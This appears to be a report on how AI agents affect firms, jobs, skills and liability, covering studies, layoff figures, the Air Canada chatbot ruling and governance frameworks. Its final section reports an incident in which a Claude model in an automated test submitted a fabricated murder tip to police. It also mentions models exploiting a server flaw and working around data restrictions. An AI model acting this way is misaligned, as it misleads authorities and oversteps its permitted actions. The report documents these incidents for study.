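An agent's value can depend on the order of the steps in a job as well as on how well it does each one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. If an AI does several steps in a row, a person only has to check the final result.

Suppose a report takes three steps: collecting data, analysing it and drafting the text. A person needs 25 minutes for each, or 75 minutes in all. An AI gets each step right 70% of the time, and a person needs 20 minutes to check its work, whether it has done one step or all three. If the result is wrong, the AI starts again and the person checks again.

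If the AI does only one step, checking its work until it gets the step right takes an average of 20 ÷ 0.7 = 29 minutes, which is longer than doing the step by hand. If the AI does all three steps, it gets everything right only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but checking takes an average of 20 ÷ 0.343 = 58 minutes, compared with 75 minutes to do the steps by hand. The firm should therefore hand over the whole report, even though it should not hand over any single step on its own.

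Gains can also arrive suddenly. If the AI improves from 50% to 60% reliability, the whole report would still take 93 minutes of checking, so people should keep writing it by hand and the improvement brings no gain. At 70%, the firm should hand over all three steps at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues offer this as another explanation of the J-curve.

Suppose somebody has to phone a client between the analysis and the drafting, and the AI cannot make the call. The AI can still do the first two steps together, but a person should draft the text, and the total rises to about 66 minutes, not counting the call. If the call could just as well come first, moving it would save seven or eight minutes per report, or almost 20 minutes with an AI that is 90% reliable. Better AI can therefore make reorganising more valuable, as long as the AI still cannot make the call itself.

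To test the model, the researchers combined Anthropic's data on what people use AI for with lists of the steps in various jobs and business processes. People tended to use AI for consecutive steps, and were more likely to use it for a given step if they used it for the steps on either side. They used AI for fewer of the steps that suited it when those steps were scattered through a process.

These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may share data or software that makes AI convenient for all of them. A language model also generated the order of steps for the occupations, though results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. The data record where people use AI but do not measure its effect on their firms' productivity. In the theoretical model, firms can gain from AI without changing anyone's job, and redrawing jobs is a further option in the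 long run. The theory therefore supports the claim that reorganising adds to the gains, but not the claim that firms gain nothing without it.

### An experiment with start-ups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the most direct test of the claim, a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All the firms received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. One randomly assigned group studied cases of firms that had reorganised their production around AI, while the other attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

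Compared with the other group, the firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour was the same.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services start-up that replaced its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with a sequence of AI programs. Another firm built a system that classified opportunities, checked compliance and priced bids. That firm went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

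Both groups had the same tools, so better technology cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers randomised information about reorganising, not reorganisation itself, and the new uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Some firms may have learned what to sell rather than how to divide their work. Kim and Koning (2026) similarly conclude in *AI-Native Firms* that building AI into the product is one of the main ways start-ups expand without large teams.

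The average revenue gain may also differ greatly from a typical firm's gain, because the biggest gains were among the top tenth. If ten firms each earn $10,000 and one grows to $100,000 while the others stay the same, average revenue is 1.9 times as high, even though nine firms gained nothing.

Start-ups are unusual places to study reorganisation because they have few established routines or departments to disrupt. A large insurer might gain more from the same lesson because it has more to improve, or less because it cannot act on the lesson within ten weeks. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much AI helps a firm that keeps its old way of working. It gives good evidence that knowing where to use AI matters, but does not show that reorganising is essential.

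### Companies that started again

Some large companies have changed their approach after a disappointing start. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four companies that had ranked highly in *Fortune*'s survey for their use of agents. At Kyndryl, which provides technology services, managers spent the first year counting agents. The chief information officer decided the count was uninformative and turned to how work flows through the business. Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. An executive there said the company had "chased too much all at once".

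The mining company Freeport-McMoRan began by looking for work that was frequent, laborious and data-heavy. It chose sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of each load depends on the by-products in it. In six months, its agents processed invoices worth about $500 million for one product line. The company reports significant savings but gives no figure.

These cases support choosing tasks carefully at least as much as they support reorganising work. Salesforce's executive described the company's problem as a lack of focus, and Freeport-McMoRan may have saved money mainly by choosing a suitable task. The companies also describe their own results, and two of the four, Salesforce and Adobe, sell agents. Lazzaro chose them because they were doing well, so her article cannot show how many others redesigned their work and still failed.

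Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall* that organisational obstacles, rather than the quality of AI models, explain most failures of AI projects. He cites research from MIT's Project NANDA, which found that about 95% of companies' generative AI trials had no measurable effect on profit or loss. In his model, a project has to pass six stages, from choosing an AI model to producing business value, and some projects fail at each. If 60% survived each stage, for example, fewer than 5% would survive all six.

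That arithmetic matches the 95% failure rate but does not explain it, because many other sets of numbers would match it too, including one in which most projects fail because the AI cannot do the job. Costa, who works for HCLTech, a company that helps others deploy technology, presents the framework as conceptual and its figures as illustrative. He also argues that the leading models now score so similarly on standard tests that the choice between them rarely decides whether a project succeeds. Even if he is right, a much better model might still make a difference.

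### Agents that fit into existing jobs

The main opposing view is that a capable enough agent would require little reorganisation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies would soon build something like a "drop-in remote worker". Today's tools need special software and new procedures because they are limited. A drop-in worker would read the company's documents, join its chat channels and ask questions when unsure, much as a new employee does, and firms already know how to absorb new employees. On this view, some companies will still be redesigning their work around weak agents when stronger ones make the effort unnecessary.

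This objection is serious. Several of the bottlenecks described above exist only because AI cannot yet do a particular step. If an agent could review code as well as a senior engineer, the software company would need fewer new rules about who reviews what, and if an agent could phone the client, nobody would have to move the call.

A large electric motor was a good replacement for a factory's steam engine, but factories gained much more from electricity once they changed their layout. Similarly, an agent that takes over a clerk's job may save the clerk's wages, but managers may not notice that the office no longer needs the job in that form. The comparison is imperfect because a sufficiently capable agent, unlike a motor, might be able to redesign the workplace. Managers would still have to accept its plan, and employees and customers would have to go along with it.

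Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They do not treat such obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask how to make testing faster. No hospital or drug company can remove this obstacle just by reorganising its own staff, so some of the necessary changes have to happen outside the firm.

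Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a reason to be careful about assuming slow change. He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd in his own predictions from March 2025. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

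Todd's results are compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view, because Todd mostly scored predictions of what AI would be able to do, and Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI capabilities to progress rapidly. A forecast of how well an agent will do a task does not cover how soon a hospital or an insurer will change its procedures to use it. But people who misjudged AI's capabilities could also misjudge how soon organisations will change.

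Whether drop-in workers are close depends on how agents perform on ordinary, untidy work. Kapoor and colleagues think AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to verify, but that the gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

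Research is unusually demanding, though, and an agent that cannot write an acceptable paper might still process invoices well enough. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so a firm that plans a three-year reorganisation around the weaknesses of today's agents is taking a considerable risk.

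## Effects on jobs, skills and hierarchy

Firms usually hand work to agents for a purpose, such as settling claims faster, but doing so can also have unplanned effects. In *Unplanned effects of intelligent agents on Internet use*, Serenko, Ruhi and Cocosila (2007) identified seven such effects, which they thought visionaries, researchers and practitioners had seldom discussed. Some concern work, and there is now enough evidence to begin checking them.

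### Seven predictions from 2007

Serenko and colleagues drew on social informatics, which studies how people design and use information technology in particular institutions and cultures. The same program may affect a bank and a family business differently, so researchers in this field do not expect to work out its consequences from its features alone. The view of agents as organisational innovations leads to a similar expectation. If the effects on workers depend on how an employer divides work and authority, rather than on the software itself, they should vary between employers with similar software.

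Three of the effects occur in organisations: "e-commerce transformation", "operational encumbrance" (roughly, extra burdens on day-to-day operations) and "security overload". The other four occur in the wider culture: "trust affliction", "skills erosion", "privacy attrition" and "social detachment". Serenko and colleagues were thinking mainly of agents that search and shop online. When they tried a shopping bot, it returned prices from $62 to $104 for an item. They also cited a 2001 newspaper article about computers eroding traditional handwriting in China.

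These predictions give no dates or amounts, so they can hardly be completely wrong, because somebody will always lose some skill to a new machine. The list also has no separate entry for job losses, which now dominate public debate about AI at work.

The term "unplanned" also needs careful use. Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025), in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, found only 15 articles in leading information-systems journals that focused mainly on unintended consequences, and most of those described harm. They criticise researchers for often not specifying who did not intend a consequence and whom it affects. For example, an employer that stops hiring trainees because agents can do their work has planned the cut in hiring, but probably not a shortage of experienced staff ten years later.

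### Layoffs and jobs that nobody fills

Suppose a department has 100 employees and 15 leave every year. It normally hires 15 replacements, but this year it hires only five because agents can do some of the work. It ends the year with 90 employees without having laid anybody off. The ten applicants it would otherwise have hired lose out, and they may never learn that the jobs would have existed.

Layoff counts do not capture this kind of change. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, and found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Using their own model, they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. In the Census Bureau's survey, by contrast, slightly more firms reported that AI had increased their employment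 than reported that it had reduced it.

The count also depends on the reasons employers give, which change quickly. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 for which employers cited AI. In October it recorded 1,265, a fall of 97%. AI did not become less capable in those five months, so the monthly figures must depend heavily on when employers choose to cut and what reason they give. A few large companies can also dominate a single month. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has suggested that the money for some roles is going to AI, whether or not AI takes over the work. A company can cut staff to pay for AI even if the software cannot do their jobs.

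Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A technology can therefore make a job unnecessary years before the employer cuts it. The lack of a large wave of AI layoffs in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*) could mean that AI cannot yet replace many people, or that employers are waiting for a recession. Goldman expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year.

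Goldman also estimates that construction work connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting the 208,000 job cuts from this figure does not give the net number of jobs AI has created, because the 208,000 is a partial count of announced cuts and the 319,000 is an estimate of growth above a trend. The construction jobs also come from building the hardware for AI, not from using AI in offices, and they end when the buildings are finished.

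*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and the non-profit group RAISE US. The study estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued along its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

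The gap of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. It is about 4.5% of the expected total, so a slowdown in white-collar employment growth of about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, for reasons other than AI, would account for the whole gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their figures on job advertisements are more directly linked to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed.

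*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US is therefore not a neutral observer. Its focus on training gives it a reason to think that workers need retraining, though its AI partners have little to gain from a finding that AI reduces hiring.

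Layoffs and slower hiring tend to hurt different people. Among workers who lose their jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over suffer most, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Slower hiring mainly affects people who do not yet have a job, many of whom are young.

### The dispute over early-career workers

The best-known evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll company ADP's records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. The paper sorted occupations into five groups, ranked by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

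Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because young workers left or lost their jobs more often than before.

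Fortune (2026) lists critics' explanations, including rising interest rates, excessive hiring by technology companies and remote work. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms, and when they adjusted for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Education is a more serious difficulty. The table compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, before and after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.

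| Firms in the sample | Gap for ages 22–25 | Gap after allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| In the data since 2018 | 17.9 points | 9.1 points |
| In the data since 2021 | 19.3 points | 5.9 points |

Neither adjusted gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. If graduate jobs are doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment removes a misleading signal. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. These possibilities are hard to tell apart using statistics on occupations.

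Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how researchers set them up. They describe the results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline.

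*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* also has some evidence that the effect on young workers' employment depends on how people use AI. Their employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This difference between occupations could arise because customer-service tasks are easier to automate than management tasks, even if every employer makes the same choices about how to use AI.

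To learn whether the employer matters, researchers need to know which employers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected this information in Denmark in late 2024 by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations such as accounting, customer support and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay.

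They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots. Those workplaces did not hire fewer people, lay off more, or change the mix of ages they hired. Workers who used chatbots had about the same pay and hours as comparable workers who did not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2% on either.

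This counts against the idea that firms adopt AI and then replace their junior staff with it, but it does not show that AI had no effect on hiring. Suppose one accounting firm encourages staff to use a chatbot, another does not, and both hire 10% fewer juniors. Comparing the two firms would show no effect, while comparing accountants with nurses would show a gap. Both firms might have cut back because they expect AI to do junior work soon, because clients now use AI to prepare their own accounts, or for a reason unrelated to AI, such as interest rates.

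Another limitation of the Danish data is that they concern chatbots and end in December 2024, before agents such as Codex and Claude Code were available. The American gap has widened since then. A new round of the survey with questions about agents would be much better evidence on the present situation than further argument about the existing data.

In the United States, research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) suggests an effect inside the firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier version as evidence that fewer people are entering junior roles. The study uses job advertisements to identify firms that adopt AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements reveal who uses general tools like chatbots. The two studies' results may still be compatible, since a firm that recruits people specifically to work on AI has probably gone further than one that only encourages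 its staff to use a chatbot.

Other research also points to a problem for young people but doesn't settle its cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that several studies have found reduced hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees fell by 5 percentage points at first, and their earnings by 13%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little change in basic pay. The Census paper partly explains the difference, as it found that some of the graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Graduates' average earnings can fall while pay for a given job holds steady if fewer of them get that job.

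The evidence on employment gives the organisational reading only modest support. Employers decide when to announce layoffs and how to explain them, but the one study that directly observed employers' chatbot policies found no difference in hiring between employers with different policies.

### What people learn when AI helps

Skills can erode because experienced people stop practising them or because beginners never acquire them. Most of the controlled research concerns beginners.

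*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment carried out for Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave about half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a test straight afterwards, they scored 50% on average and the others 67%.

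Results varied widely around the average, and programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas generally did much better than those who handed the coding over to it. Shen and Tamkin did not randomly assign people to these ways of using the assistant, so more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and remembered more. The experiment was also small and covered a single session, and the assistant was a chatbot, not an agent. An agent that does the whole task would give the user even fewer chances to learn, unless the user studies the result.

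In a larger trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of the same AI (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version instructed to give hints that teachers had helped prepare, and not to give away answers. A third group had only their books and notes.

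| Students practised with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Both versions used the same underlying model, so the harm came from how students could use it rather than from AI itself. An employer setting up an agent for trainees can similarly have it write the report or comment on a trainee's draft. The hint-giving version greatly improved practice scores, but it did not produce better exam results than books and notes. A manager who judged trainees by the work they produced with AI could therefore easily overestimate what they had learned. Deadlines also make the quick answer more tempting for employees than for students, who are in class to learn.

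In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and staff decided whether to send them. With the assistant, staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, with larger gains for less experienced people. During outages, staff who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

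That company kept a person in every conversation. Klarna's chatbot handles two-thirds of customer chats without one, so no employee learns from its replies in those chats. Both companies could have bought much the same language model. The managers' choice of arrangement determined whether the technology trained junior staff or took away the work they would have learned from.

The best-known evidence on how AI affects people who already have a skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel) at four centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths. They compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors carried out *without* AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction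 and 22.4% afterwards.

A drop of six percentage points is large enough to worry about, but this was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. If the doctors did lose some of their skill, the extent of the loss could depend on how hospitals schedule work as well as on the software. A hospital could schedule regular examinations without AI, much as airlines have pilots practise manual flying.

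AI can also widen what people are able to do, which the prediction of skills erosion does not take into account. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than similar workers to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work that requires no formal qualification. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. People who were about to change careers anyway may have been keener to try chatbots, so AI may not be the cause.

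The greater risk may come from the combined effect of firms' hiring decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. Employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, and those workers mostly gained it in junior jobs. A firm that trains beginners pays for their mistakes, and a competitor may then hire them away, so each firm has a reason to let others do the training. Agents strengthen that reason by doing the simple work that used to make a beginner worth employing. If every firm reasons this way, all of them will eventually be short of experienced staff, and no single firm can solve the problem by changing its own hiring.

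### From doing the work to specifying and checking it

People who delegate to an agent spend less time carrying out a task and more time explaining what they want and judging the result. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied this change among users of the coding tool Cursor in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*. Programmers accepted agents' code about 6% more often for each additional standard deviation of experience. Experienced programmers may write clearer instructions or choose more suitable tasks. However, a higher acceptance rate does not necessarily indicate better judgement, because careless reviewers would also accept more code.

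If experience does help, agents make things harder for beginners, because the remaining work suits people who learned to write code by hand and new programmers have fewer chances to do that. Some employers already seem to be asking more of new recruits. In *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the consulting firm PwC's view that junior roles still exist but have become jobs that young workers struggle to get. Some caution is warranted because PwC advises companies on reorganising their staff.

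The Danish survey gives the clearest evidence that this shift depends on the employer. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI at workplaces with an AI initiative, compared with 8% at workplaces without one. The tasks included drafting with AI, checking its output for quality and compliance, and writing rules for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks, so the division of work had changed for non-users too.

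Employers also had a large influence on how much workers used chatbots. Where employers did nothing, about 40% of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7% used them daily, compared with 93% and 28% where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and provided training. Employers that promote chatbots may attract people who like new technology, so training and encouragement probably do not explain the whole difference. But all these workers had access to similar chatbots, so the software alone is unlikely to have determined how their jobs changed.

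Checking agents' work can become a burden, and the evidence for "operational encumbrance" is strongest here. At the software company whose programmers doubled their output, managers partly automated the extra reviewing. They could instead have limited how much code the agents produced, or moved programmers into review. Managers decided who, if anyone, would do the extra work that the software made possible.

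*AI & Humans*, an essay on the website of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, treats supervising agents as a form of management. It argues that an organisation can add as many agents as it likes almost instantly, but someone has to give each one a useful part of the job. A junior programmer with ten agents therefore needs skills that companies used to expect only from a team leader. The comparison is limited, because supervising agents gives the programmer no authority over colleagues, and the essay includes no measurements of how well junior staff do this work.

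### Fewer layers, or fewer people at the bottom

Agents could flatten an organisation by removing its middle levels, but they could also remove the lowest level and leave the rest. The economist Luis Garicano's theory, published in 2000, helps explain the difference. In it, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, so the number of specialists or managers a firm needs depends on how many problems reach them.

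A hypothetical office receives 500 cases a week and has ten clerks, who can each handle 50. They settle 80% of cases and pass the other 100 to specialists, who can each handle 25. If the office buys an agent, it can use it to advise the clerks, who can then settle 90% of cases, or have it settle the easy 80% by itself and send the rest straight to specialists.

| | Before | Agent advises clerks | Agent settles easy cases |
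|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Specialists | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total staff | 14 | 12 | 4 |

In the middle column, the office becomes flatter and the clerks gain authority, because they decide cases that used to go to a specialist. In the last column, the agent has the authority the clerks used to have, and nobody in the office is learning to become a specialist. Both arrangements could use the same software. The last one saves far more in wages, at least until a specialist retires, so competition may push many employers towards it. An effect can therefore depend on employers' decisions and still look similar at most employers, which makes the organisational reading harder to test by looking for variation among them.

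Older technology has moved authority downwards in at least one case. Benbya and colleagues cite research showing that sending prescriptions electronically unexpectedly allowed pharmacists to take on more responsibility and gain professional influence. A change in how pharmacists received information was enough to alter their position relative to doctors, even without new diagnostic software.

Evidence on hierarchy in firms that use agents is still thin. Kim and Koning describe start-ups built around AI as flatter than others. Garicano's theory would predict this if AI lets employees solve more problems themselves. However, founders who dislike management may be especially keen on AI, and a young firm can stay flat without cutting anyone's job. An established insurer with five layers of managers would have to decide which layers to remove, and its managers would have some influence over that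 decision.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. The pairs made advertisements for a think tank in a shared online workspace, where the agent could send messages and edit the text and pictures. People working with an agent spent less effort editing text directly and more discussing what to produce. They were about 60% more productive per person. Their text was better, but pairs of people produced better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from both kinds of team performed about equally well.

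People who worked with an agent also sent 23% fewer social messages, which fits the 2007 prediction of "social detachment". This is a weak test of the prediction, because the participants were strangers doing a short task and people have less reason to make small talk with a program. Colleagues who have lunch together might not become more distant when each has an agent.

The 60% gain in Ju and Aral's experiment is per person, and a mixed team has only one person, so one person with an agent would produce about 80% as much as two people working together. An employer with two copywriters could give each an agent and get about 60% more advertisements, or keep only one, with an agent, and get about 20% fewer. Ju and Aral assigned the teams themselves, so their experiment cannot show which option employers would choose.

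## Who answers for what an agent does

Whether an employer keeps two copywriters or one copywriter with an agent, some of the work will go wrong, and somebody will have to correct it or pay for the damage. The law does not divide responsibility neatly between the developer, who would answer for the agent as an artefact, and the deployer, who would answer for it as a way of organising work.

### The Air Canada case

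In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not accept claims after the journey, a rule it had published on another page of the website. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and in February 2024 won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

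Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and described the argument as "a remarkable submission". In a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, the tribunal answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether a customer got information from an ordinary page or from a chatbot.

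Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. The tribunal found the airline negligent in how it ran its website, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence, even if the customer had been just as badly misled.

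The tribunal described the chatbot as an artefact and still held Air Canada liable as its deployer. Moffatt had dealt only with the airline, which had chosen to use the chatbot to answer its customers. The tribunal seems to have received no evidence about who designed or programmed the chatbot, so the decision leaves open whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from a supplier.

Calling the chatbot a worker would not have helped Air Canada either, since employers are generally liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. The defence could succeed only if the chatbot were an independent party, which would have left Moffatt with a claim against something that could not be served with legal papers or pay damages.

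The decision does not bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information. Agents that make bookings or payments also raise the question of whether a firm has to honour a deal that nobody there knew about. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

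### What an organisation has to settle

Singapore has the most direct official guidance on what reasonable care requires of a deployer. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority developed a framework to help organisations deploy agents responsibly, according to the ministry press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people "meaningfully accountable", putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly.

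The authority launched the framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, as Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and that the framework covers both agents they bought and agents they built. This comes close to treating agents as a management matter.

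In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with narrower technical questions. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and sought comments on agents' security and on their identity and authorisation in two consultations that closed by early April. The law firm Pillsbury says the identity project is looking for practical ways to authenticate agents, define their permissions and control their actions, and could lead to a demonstration using existing standards. None of this is binding, but regulators and large buyers often borrow from NIST's work.

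Suppose an airline lets an agent decide claims for bereavement refunds. It would have to settle at least the following.

| Matter | A possible rule | What the rule guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account | Records in which a clerk appears to have made the agent's payments |
| Permissions | It can read bookings and refund the original card, but cannot edit fare rules | A mistake or an attack that reaches other systems |
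| Limits on authority | C$500 per claim and C$10,000 per day | Many small errors that add up |
| Approval | A clerk decides larger or doubtful claims | Large errors |
| Records | The airline keeps each request, the documents, the version of the instructions and the name of any approver | Disputes that nobody can reconstruct |
| Inventory | A central list shows where the agent runs and what it may decide | A forgotten agent that still applies last year's policy |
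| Named owner | The head of refunds can change the limits or switch the agent off | Everyone assuming that someone else is watching |

The daily limit is easy to overlook. At the shoe shop, where every mistaken refund was within the €50 limit, a further limit of €1,000 a day would have kept the weekend's loss to €3,000 instead of €8,000. On a busy day, though, customers with valid claims would have to wait for a clerk.

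Approval steps are useful only if people have time for them. If the airline receives 400 claims a day and a clerk needs three minutes to check one, checking them all takes 20 hours. If only 40 claims go to a clerk, that takes two hours, and checking a random 5% of the other 360 adds just under an hour. Requiring one clerk to approve all 400 in a working day would seem stricter, but it would leave little more than a minute for each claim and so would be unlikely to make anyone meaningfully accountable.

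An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires most federal agencies to update their inventories of AI uses every year and to name a chief AI officer. But an agent's named owner also needs power over it. If the head of refunds cannot see the agent's logs or change its instructions, the airline has made that person answerable for mistakes they cannot prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Somebody also has to maintain the accounts, limits and logs for every agent, a burden much like the "security overload" that Serenko and colleagues predicted in 2007.

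### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes an incident that shows how a small gap in an agent's limits can go unnoticed. It also covers cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a flaw in a server's software or worked around restrictions on data. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description.

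According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ by a day). According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had known nothing about it. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. The department nevertheless called the delay "unacceptable".

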